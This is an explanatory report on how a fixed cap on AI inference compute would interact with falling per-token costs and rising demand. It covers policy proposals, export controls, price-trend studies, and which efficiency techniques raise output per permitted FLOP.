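# Falling cost per token and rising demand under a fixed cap on AI inference compute

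## What would a cap on AI inference compute limit?

An inference cap limits the total computing power that people may use to run AI models. Inference means running a model, that is, giving it a question or task and letting it produce a result. Training is the earlier work of making the model, in which a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Roughly speaking, a developer trains a model once, and inference happens every time somebody uses it.

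Policy on AI computing power, or "compute", has so far concentrated on training. Inference has drawn attention more recently, partly because developers can now make a model more capable when it is used, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in one that uses more compute during inference. A limit on training alone could therefore miss the second model. Inference can also be the larger part of the computing bill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that puts it at about four times training.

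### Tokens and operations

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The work of processing a token is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does it, just as liters measure water and liters per minute measure its flow. The notation confuses many readers. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* uses "petaFLOPS" for speed, with a capital S for "per second", while Ansari uses "FLOPs" for a total.

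As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per active parameter for each token. The chip multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number, then adds the product to a running sum. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count as active. The rule leaves out the operations needed to look back over earlier text, so it gives too low a figure for very long documents.

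A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer, a few paragraphs long, takes about 10^14 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would take about a tenth of a second to produce the answer. In practice it would take longer, because chips that serve models usually run well below their peak.

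### Capacity caps and operations caps

A cap on inference compute can limit either the hardware or the amount of calculation, since "compute" can mean both, as it does in LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how limits would affect AI research, distinguishes "hardware caps" from "FLOP caps", which limit the operations an actor uses in a given period. For inference, the same distinction is between a capacity cap, which limits the peak FLOP/s of the chips allowed to serve models, and an operations cap, which limits the FLOP those chips actually execute in a day, month or year.

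The choice between a capacity cap and an operations cap affects how much an operator can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at peak for a full day, they would execute about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If they achieve only 30 percent of that, because demand drops at night and the chips spend time waiting for data, they execute 2.6 × 10^22. If engineers then raise the 30 percent to 60, a capacity cap allows the company to serve twice as many tokens with the same chips. Under an operations cap set at the old daily total, it could not serve more tokens by using the chips more fully. However, an operations cap lets the company install extra chips for busy hours and leave them idle the rest of the time, which a capacity cap forbids.

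Inspectors can check a capacity cap by counting chips, but the rule has to specify a number format because most AI chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An operations cap requires a meter on every chip or logs that outsiders can trust. Current practice falls short of this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that there is no universal agreement on how to measure a model's compute, and that companies do not necessarily track how much compute even their training runs used.

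A cap must also specify whether it applies to each AI system or to all inference worldwide. A worldwide cap limits total inference compute. A per-system cap limits how fast each system can work, but not how many systems run at once, just as a speed limit applies to every car but doesn't limit the number of cars or the total distance driven. Most proposed limits on inference are closer to per-system caps.

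### When a cap binds

A cap has no effect unless demand would otherwise exceed it. Suppose a town parking lot has 100 spaces and charges a fee that just covers its running costs. If 60 drivers want to park at that fee on Tuesday and 150 on Saturday, the limit is slack on Tuesday and binds on Saturday. The scarcity price is what a driver would pay, on top of the fee, for one more space, so it is zero on Tuesday and positive on Saturday. For an inference cap, the scarcity price is what a user would pay for the right to one more FLOP, above the cost of computing it.

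The number of drivers who turn up depends partly on the parking fee. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% fee cut brings 0.5% more drivers, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it brings 2% more, the elasticity is 2. Drivers may also come for reasons unrelated to the fee, such as a new cinema next door. Economists call that a demand shift, and in AI it happens when models improve or new users arrive.

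### What governments and researchers have proposed

No government or treaty now caps the total compute used to serve AI models. Ansari's survey of compute thresholds covers measures from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The UK's emerging code of practice has no statutory force. All three measures concern training, and none imposes a duty on inference.

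*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify numerical thresholds, and all four prohibit something above a total number of FLOP. Only two of the four also set a strict limit in FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets it at 10^19, and an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets it at 10^20.

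In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that every jurisdiction hosting AI systems impose two hard limits. The total compute used to produce any model output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no model could run inference at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Both figures are starting points, open to adjustment. By Aguirre's conversion, 1,000 H100s supply about 10^18 FLOP/s during inference, so the rate limit equals about 100,000 H100s. A model with 100 billion active parameters could produce 500 million tokens a second before reaching the limit.

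This limit applies to each AI system, which Aguirre describes as connected neural networks together with other software. It is meant to stop a system from becoming too powerful or operating too fast for people to control, and it does not restrict the number of systems. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each chip matched an H100, they could legally run about 200 systems at once, each at Aguirre's limit.

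It is not entirely clear what counts as one system when many customers share the same machines. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the inference rate along a series of outputs, as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. An earlier calculation counts toward an output only if changing it could have changed the output. Two strangers' conversations do not affect each other, so by this definition each is a separate series. A chat that runs at 100 tokens a second on the same 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one five-millionth of the limit. But the appendixes also offer an approximation, in which the rate of a model running steadily is about the total speed of the cluster it runs on. By that measure, a company that serves millions of separate customers from one very large cluster could exceed the 10^20 FLOP/s limit. Even then, the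 company could split its customers among several smaller clusters, so the world total would remain uncapped.

Aguirre also describes chip features that governments could use to enforce a broader cap. "Metered inference" would let a chip perform only a licensed amount of work, counted in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, before it needed new permission. An operations cap requires this kind of mechanism. A "speed limit" would hold a model below a set rate of inference.

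Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses "global compute cap" in a different sense. The draft treaty, written with Akash Wasil, would have states prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. The cap is global because the same ceiling applies in every country, not because it limits the world's total compute. It would ban inference on any model above the higher threshold, but would not limit how many chips the owner of a permitted model could use to run it.

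The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has published a much more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would erode the training limits. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

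Running existing models would remain legal, since the draft is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that Scher and colleagues consider safe. A monitored data center could therefore use every chip for inference without reaching any limit. One reason they give for not capping inference is that controls on it would be more invasive than controls on training. They treat inference controls as a fallback that governments would need, in addition to training limits, if somebody had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

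The MIRI draft could still restrict total inference indirectly, by capping chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten list such caps in two of the eight proposals, including this one. A cap on the production of AI chips would slow the growth of the world's capacity for both training and inference, but capacity would keep rising as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones. If the cap counted chips regardless of their speed, capacity would also rise whenever a faster design replaced a slower one.

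### The American country caps of 2025

Export controls have come closer to an aggregate limit than any treaty draft has. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set ceilings on the advanced chips that many countries could import. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* expresses these allocations in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each allocation was therefore a kind of cap on the capacity of imported chips, whether their owners used them for training or for inference.

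The export rule had large gaps as a cap on national totals. Companies with a special authorization from BIS either had their own allocations or needed none, and their chips did not count against the host country's ceiling. Because the rule covered only exports, it also placed no limit on chips inside the United States.

The ceilings were never really tested, so they offer no evidence on how a fixed ceiling works as AI becomes more efficient. Companies had 120 days before they had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, and on May 13, 2025, two days before that period ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury explained at the time that the rule remained legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that the announcement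 was also a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The Diffusion Rule formally ended in November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports its repeal, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in effect from November 19, that restored earlier license requirements and added new ones for five countries.

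### Two ways for a fixed cap to loosen

Suppose governments capped AI inference worldwide at 10^24 FLOP a day and kept the cap fixed. At 10^14 FLOP per answer, the cap would allow 10 billion answers a day. If engineers halved the compute needed per answer without losing quality, it would allow 20 billion. A fixed cap allows more output whenever efficiency improves, and a cap on compute would not necessarily stop the research behind such improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined a catalog of past algorithmic innovations and found that limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them.

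A cap can also loosen in the sense that permitted compute becomes less scarce, which depends on how many answers users want. Suppose that before the improvement they wanted 12 billion answers a day at a price that just covered the cost of computing. Those answers needed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap was binding. After the improvement, each answer costs half as much, and people will want more of them. If they now want 15 billion, they need 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the cap is slack and the scarcity price falls to zero. If they want 40 billion, perhaps because the models have also become better, they need 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the shortage is worse than at the start even though the cap allows twice as many answers.

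Which sense matters depends on what the cap is for. A government that worries about how much work AI systems do, for instance in cyberattacks or AI research, should watch permitted output, and its cap would weaken in both cases. The price of permits will matter to a business that needs them and to a government that wants to know how strong the pressure to cheat or to raise the cap will become.

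## How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely, in large part because they measure different prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

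### Three prices

The price per token is what a company charges to use its model, usually quoted in dollars per million tokens. Users of a model can compare its price from one year to the next. The price per token at a fixed level of performance is the lowest, or sometimes the average, price among all models that perform equally well, including new ones. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of it as the expected cost of generating a correct solution. If an attempt costs 1 cent and succeeds half the time, a correct solution costs 2 cents on average.

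Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A year later, its list price is still $10, but a rival sells an equally accurate model for $2 per million tokens. The price per token at fixed performance has therefore fallen by 80%. But the rival's model reasons at length before it answers and uses 8,000 tokens per attempt, so each correct answer costs 3.2 cents, 60% more than with the original model.

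The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, on a setting that makes it reason at length, used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2, on a low setting, reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell roughly threefold, but the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

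Zhu tried to measure all three prices, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. To hold performance fixed, Zhu used thousands of test scores to give each model a single capability rating, then estimated how the price of models with a given rating changed from month to month. Statisticians have long used this method, called a hedonic index, to track computer prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%.

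All of that decline came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about as much. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because the data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the result for completed tasks reported in an earlier version of the paper.

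### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most extensive estimate so far. It tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond (a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology) and a set of chess puzzles.

Most recent models have several settings for how long they reason, so there may be many ways to reach 75% on an exam. A large model might do it with short answers for 5 cents a question, and a small one with long answers for 2 cents. As Zhu describes it, the method takes the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance. In this example the price is 2 cents a question, and it falls only when someone offers a cheaper combination.

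The price of a given score has fallen by an average of about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the decline at 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. They say coarser evidence suggests a similar rate of decline since late 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

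The best-known example is GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is far above the average rate.

The example is so extreme partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that this rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

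Roodman and Bye think their numbers are reasonably representative, but warn against treating them as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay for AI in practice. The averages also include long periods with little change. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching the study's FrontierMath threshold changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The threefold saving at a score of 27% suggests that the pattern may depend on the score chosen.

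Two readers raised further objections in comments on Roodman and Bye's article. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so prices may have fallen partly because investors subsidize users. That could explain some of the decline, but a steady subsidy lowers the price only once. For example, a company that went from charging its full costs to charging half of them would halve its price. Subsidies would have to keep growing very quickly to produce much of a 13-fold fall every year.

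The other reader argued that finishing real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. This seems right for many jobs. If an AI system drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer spends $99 of time checking it, a 13-fold fall in the AI's price saves the client less than 1%. But the lawyer's checking uses little or no AI compute, so the cost of the AI's own work is still the more useful figure for an inference cap.

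It is harder to explain why Roodman's fall is so much larger than Zhu's 40%, which is only about 1.7-fold. Zhu tracked typical prices across the market, while Roodman tracked the cheapest option, but that accounts for only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability fell by about 1.6-fold a year for one level and 2.3-fold for a higher one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from models that need fewer tokens per question, from the scores Roodman chose, and from the inclusion of 2023 and 2024. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices during the period both studies cover, which is too few to settle the matter.

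### Chips, algorithms and competition

A company can cut its price because it can do the same work with fewer operations, because chips have become cheaper, or because a competitor has forced it to accept a smaller profit. A lower price alone therefore doesn't show how much less computing a task requires. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tries to separate these causes.

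They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model had used on a benchmark. This gave them the cost of running the whole test. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition called the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software engineering. For each benchmark they then fitted an equation of this form:

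log(cost) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)

The score term accounts for better models tending to cost more, so *c* is the rate at which the cost changes over time for models with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues rescaled the scores before fitting the equation because a gain from 95% to 99% is much harder than one from 50% to 54%. In their main analysis, they left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since few customers would have a reason to buy it.

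The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the AIME problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the overall decline as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Like Epoch AI in its 2025 analysis, they found that costs fell much faster at higher levels of performance. The decline was 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

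To remove the effect of competition, the study looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so one that charged far more than its costs would lose customers. Prices for these models should therefore follow costs fairly closely. They fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME problems.

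Gundlach and colleagues then divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. They assumed that the cost of computing power falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much (1/0.7) a year later. Dividing 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3. They attribute this remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and more efficient model designs.

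The analysis cited for the hardware figure describes a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3, not 1.43. With 1.3, the algorithmic factor would be about 3.6. The change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the AIME problems.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, even those that were worse and more expensive than earlier ones, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than it should have fallen from cheaper hardware alone. They argue that developers often aim for other things, such as speed or skills that the test does not measure. Still, the factor of 3 describes the best open models for their cost, and progress among open models in general may have been slower.

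These figures allow a rough check on Epoch's 13-fold decline. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together account for a factor of 1.43 × 3, or about 4.3. Dividing 13 by 4.3 leaves a factor of about 3 that neither explains. This factor would still be close to 3 if a dollar bought anywhere from 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year.

Part of the remaining decline reflects a difference between the two studies. Gundlach and colleagues found a total decline of 5-fold to 10-fold, which leaves a factor of only 1.2 to 2.3 after accounting for hardware and algorithms. Falling profit margins probably explain some of that remainder. Prices for all models fell only slightly faster than prices for open models on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast on the AIME problems.

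Competition could also explain why price declines slow down. A company that charges three times its costs can cut its price threefold, but only once. After that, its price can fall only as fast as its costs, unless it sells at a loss. Roodman and Bye found that two years after a score was first reached, prices were falling 4.7-fold per year, close to the 4.3-fold that improvements in hardware and algorithms would produce by themselves. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if most of the initial premium had disappeared by then.

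The check is also rough because the two studies cover different periods and mostly different benchmarks, and because the causes overlap. For example, if companies that run open models have learned to keep their chips busier, the "algorithmic" factor of 3 already includes that saving, and adding it again as better use of chips would count it twice.

Some of the "algorithmic" gain may come from hardware. Faster memory and faster connections between chips reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, which raises output without raising peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If the price of computing power leaves out these improvements, dividing by it removes too little of the hardware gain.

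The 13-fold figure is therefore far too high an estimate of how quickly the output from a fixed number of operations will grow. Cheaper chips and thinner margins reduce the price of an answer without reducing the number of operations it takes. The factor of 3 is a better starting point for somebody setting an inference cap, although it too includes some gains that would not increase output per operation.

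### Why the newest models cost more to run

The price of a given level of performance is falling, but many customers want the best models, which have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The models were larger and produced longer reasoning. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

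Higher spending also accounts for some of the improvement in test scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores rose about half as fast as usual. Fixing the cost made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this trend will place a lasting economic burden on AI. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, summarizes his argument. Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. According to Ord, this works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. An agent completes longer programming jobs by writing more, running more tools and checking more of its own work. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but somebody has to pay for the additional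 output every time the model does a job.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use compute. His evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a set of AIME problems, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much. If so, developers who want better results will often find it cheaper to let their models run longer.

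Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often take more steps. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods could also change the result. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with additional compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale.

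Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of any particular task falls after a model first manages it. Ord looked at how the cost of running agents changed as they became able to complete longer tasks, but every model in that comparison was among the best in the world when it came out, so the comparison misses the later fall in each task's cost. Developers can reduce that cost by training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, a technique called distillation, and by teaching models to reason more concisely. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

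There may be limits to how cheap AI can get. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size will never make good general-purpose agents, however well developers train them. It also notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly AI is getting cheaper for real work.

Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different customers. A company that has used AI to sort the same kind of customer email since 2024 can switch to cheaper models as they appear, so its costs should have fallen dramatically. A software company that gives each new model longer and harder jobs may pay more every year, even though last year's jobs have become cheap. Total demand for compute depends on the mix of these two kinds of work.

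## Which efficiency gains give more output per permitted FLOP?

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins let an AI company charge less, but they don't let it serve more answers under a cap on FLOP. To serve more, the company has to raise its output per FLOP, which is the number of tasks of a fixed quality it completes for each permitted operation.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, but this figure combines different kinds of improvement. Some reduce the operations needed for an answer. Others keep the chips busier, which gives more output under a capacity cap but not under an operations cap. A few use extra operations.

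### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens together and stores some intermediate results for each one in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them later. During decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, reading the cache before each new token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The model runs on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected Nvidia chips. The rack peaks at 720 PFLOP/s (7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which its memory can deliver data, is 576 terabytes per second. Each user sends 8,000 input tokens and receives 1,000 output tokens, and the rack serves a batch of *B* users at once.

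The chips have to do calculations and also move data in and out of memory. They can largely do both at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that the slower of the two determines how long a stage takes:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

The computing time depends on two formulas:

FLOP per token for the parameters = 2 × active parameters

FLOP per token for attention = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

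Attention is the part of the model that uses information from earlier text. For each earlier token, it uses two lists of numbers, a key of length d_k and a value of length d_v. A model has many layers, and each layer has several "heads" that do this separately. The context length is the number of earlier tokens, so attention takes more computation as the text gets longer.

In prefill, the parameters require 8,000 × 64 billion operations per user, or about 5.1 × 10^14, which would take the rack about 0.7 milliseconds at peak speed. Attention raises the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack also has to read all 1 trillion parameters from memory. At half a byte each, they total 500 gigabytes and take about 0.9 milliseconds to move, but the rack only has to do this once for the whole batch. With 500 users, prefill takes about 500 milliseconds of computing and only about 1 millisecond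 of moving data, so computing speed is the bottleneck.

Decode is very different, because the rack has to read the parameters again for every output token. Each token uses only 32 billion of them, but different tokens use different ones, so a large batch needs almost all of them. Reading them takes 868 milliseconds for 1,000 output tokens, however many users there are, and reading the cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The article gives both 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per user for the calculations. With 500 users, moving data would take about 1,120 milliseconds and computing only 150 to 250, so the processors would be idle most of the time.

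Operators can use some of this idle time to start the prefill for the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. With *B* users, a full cycle then takes the longer of 1.5*B* milliseconds of computing and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds of moving data. The two are equal at about 870 users. Until then, adding users increases the rack's output because they share each read of the parameters. Beyond 870, the processors are fully busy, and more users only make the service slower for everyone. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the rack reaches this point at 130 users.

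Assuming that chips work perfectly, these formulas give an output of more than 600,000 tokens per second for the rack, including the benefit of speculative decoding, a technique described below. To make the estimate more realistic, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate to 400,000 output tokens per second. The figure is still uncertain because the tests with the highest output used much smaller systems than a full rack.

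### Sorting the gains

Time that chips spend waiting for memory counts against a cap on capacity but not against a cap on operations, so the same improvement can have quite different effects under the two caps.

| Change | Capacity cap | Operations cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | No effect | No effect |
| Smaller or distilled model | More output | More output |
| Sparser model | More output, but less so when memory is the bottleneck | More output |
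| Prompt caching | More output | More output |
| Sparse attention | More output | More output |
| Lower number precision | More output, depending on which format the cap counts | No direct effect, unless shorter numbers count for less |
| More memory bandwidth | More output when memory is the bottleneck | Little effect |
| Better chip utilization | More output | Little effect |
| Speculative decoding | More output when memory is the bottleneck | Less output |
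| Latent attention | More output when memory is the bottleneck | Less output, unless it allows enough extra caching |

Making the model smaller, for instance by distillation, is the simplest improvement. A model with half as many active parameters needs about half as many operations per token, not counting attention.

A sparse model saves operations by using only a small share of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses about 3% of its trillion parameters, so a model of the same size that used all of them would need about 31 times as many operations per token. Under an operations cap, the whole saving can go toward more output, but under a capacity cap the benefit is smaller during decode because the chips still have to read nearly all the parameters from memory.

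Prompt caching can save even more compute when the user is an AI agent. An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one job, resending the whole history each time. With prompt caching, the operator keeps the key-value cache from the previous call, so the model only has to process the new text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 393 recordings of real coding sessions. In a run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens.

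One system in these tests found about 92% of the input in its cache. At that rate, the model would process about 7,100 uncached tokens for a request of median length, instead of all 88,400. This cuts the operations that use the model's parameters to about a twelfth, although the model must still compute attention over the full history for each uncached token.

Caching needs a lot of memory, which neither kind of cap counts. The system that reached 92% used Nvidia's B300 chips and served 384 sessions at once. A system of B200 chips, which have two-thirds as much memory, had a similar share of the input in its cache but served only 196 sessions at once. It also had to fetch much more of the cached data from slower memory.

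Poor software can waste most of the benefit. In another test, on the MiniMax M3 model, Quilici and colleagues found that a group of chips reused only 28.8% of the input when it could have reused 96%, so it processed about 18 times as much input as necessary (71% instead of 4%). Each chip kept a separate part of the cache, so when a session moved to another chip, that chip had to process the entire history again. Fixing a problem like this would give more output under either cap.

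A test by WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius suggests how the gains might differ. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips with 512 simultaneous coding sessions, for eight hours in each configuration. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), adding shared storage for the cache increased output 3.7-fold on the same chips. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Removing all of that repetition would leave 40% of the prefill operations, so a cap on operations would allow at most 2.5 times as much output. The rest of the 3.7-fold gain presumably came from using the chips more fully. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an interest in a good result.

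Sparse attention compares each token with a selection of earlier tokens rather than all of them, which saves both operations and memory traffic. Some models replace ordinary attention in many of their layers. Qwen3.5, for instance, uses a method that keeps a summary of fixed size, so the memory it needs in those layers doesn't grow with the text. These methods save more on longer inputs. In Epoch AI's example with 8,000 input tokens, attention accounts for about a fifth of all operations, so removing it would raise output per operation by about 25%. With 128,000 tokens, attention would take more operations than multiplying by the model's parameters does.

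### Gains from using chips more fully

Operators can also get much more output from the same chips by serving more users at once. Nexithon Technologies describes an official test of Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newer rack, in which total output rose from 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests to 48,929 with 1,536, about 61 times as many. But each user's speed fell from about 161 tokens per second to 32, and at the higher load one request in ten took more than nine seconds to produce its first token.

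Under a capacity cap, an operator could therefore serve far more customers by making them wait longer. Under an operations cap, the operator would have much less reason to do this, because each token takes about the same number of operations in a large batch as in a small one.

Software can raise output without such a large sacrifice in speed. Nvidia claims, according to DataCentreNews UK, that four months of software improvements made GB200 systems up to five times as good at serving requests quickly. Typical gains were probably smaller, but a limit on peak FLOP/s could still become much less restrictive even if nobody installed a new chip or released a better model.

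### Spending operations to save memory traffic

During decode, the processors are often waiting for data, so an operator can run extra calculations with almost no delay. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated and discarding the rest. The chips read the main model's parameters once for the group of tokens instead of once per token.

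Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple the speed of decode for a batch of a given size. Prefill doesn't get faster, so total output rises 1.6-fold to 2-fold. If computing speed is already the bottleneck, speculative decoding gives no benefit.

Speculative decoding makes the main model do work on guesses it then throws away. If the model processes five tokens in each pass and produces three usable output tokens, decode takes about 67% more operations per output token. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, most of the operations are in prefill, so the total for the parameters rises by only about 7%. For a short question that leads to a very long chain of reasoning, it would rise by nearly the full 67%. A company under an operations cap might turn speculative decoding off for such questions and accept slower answers.

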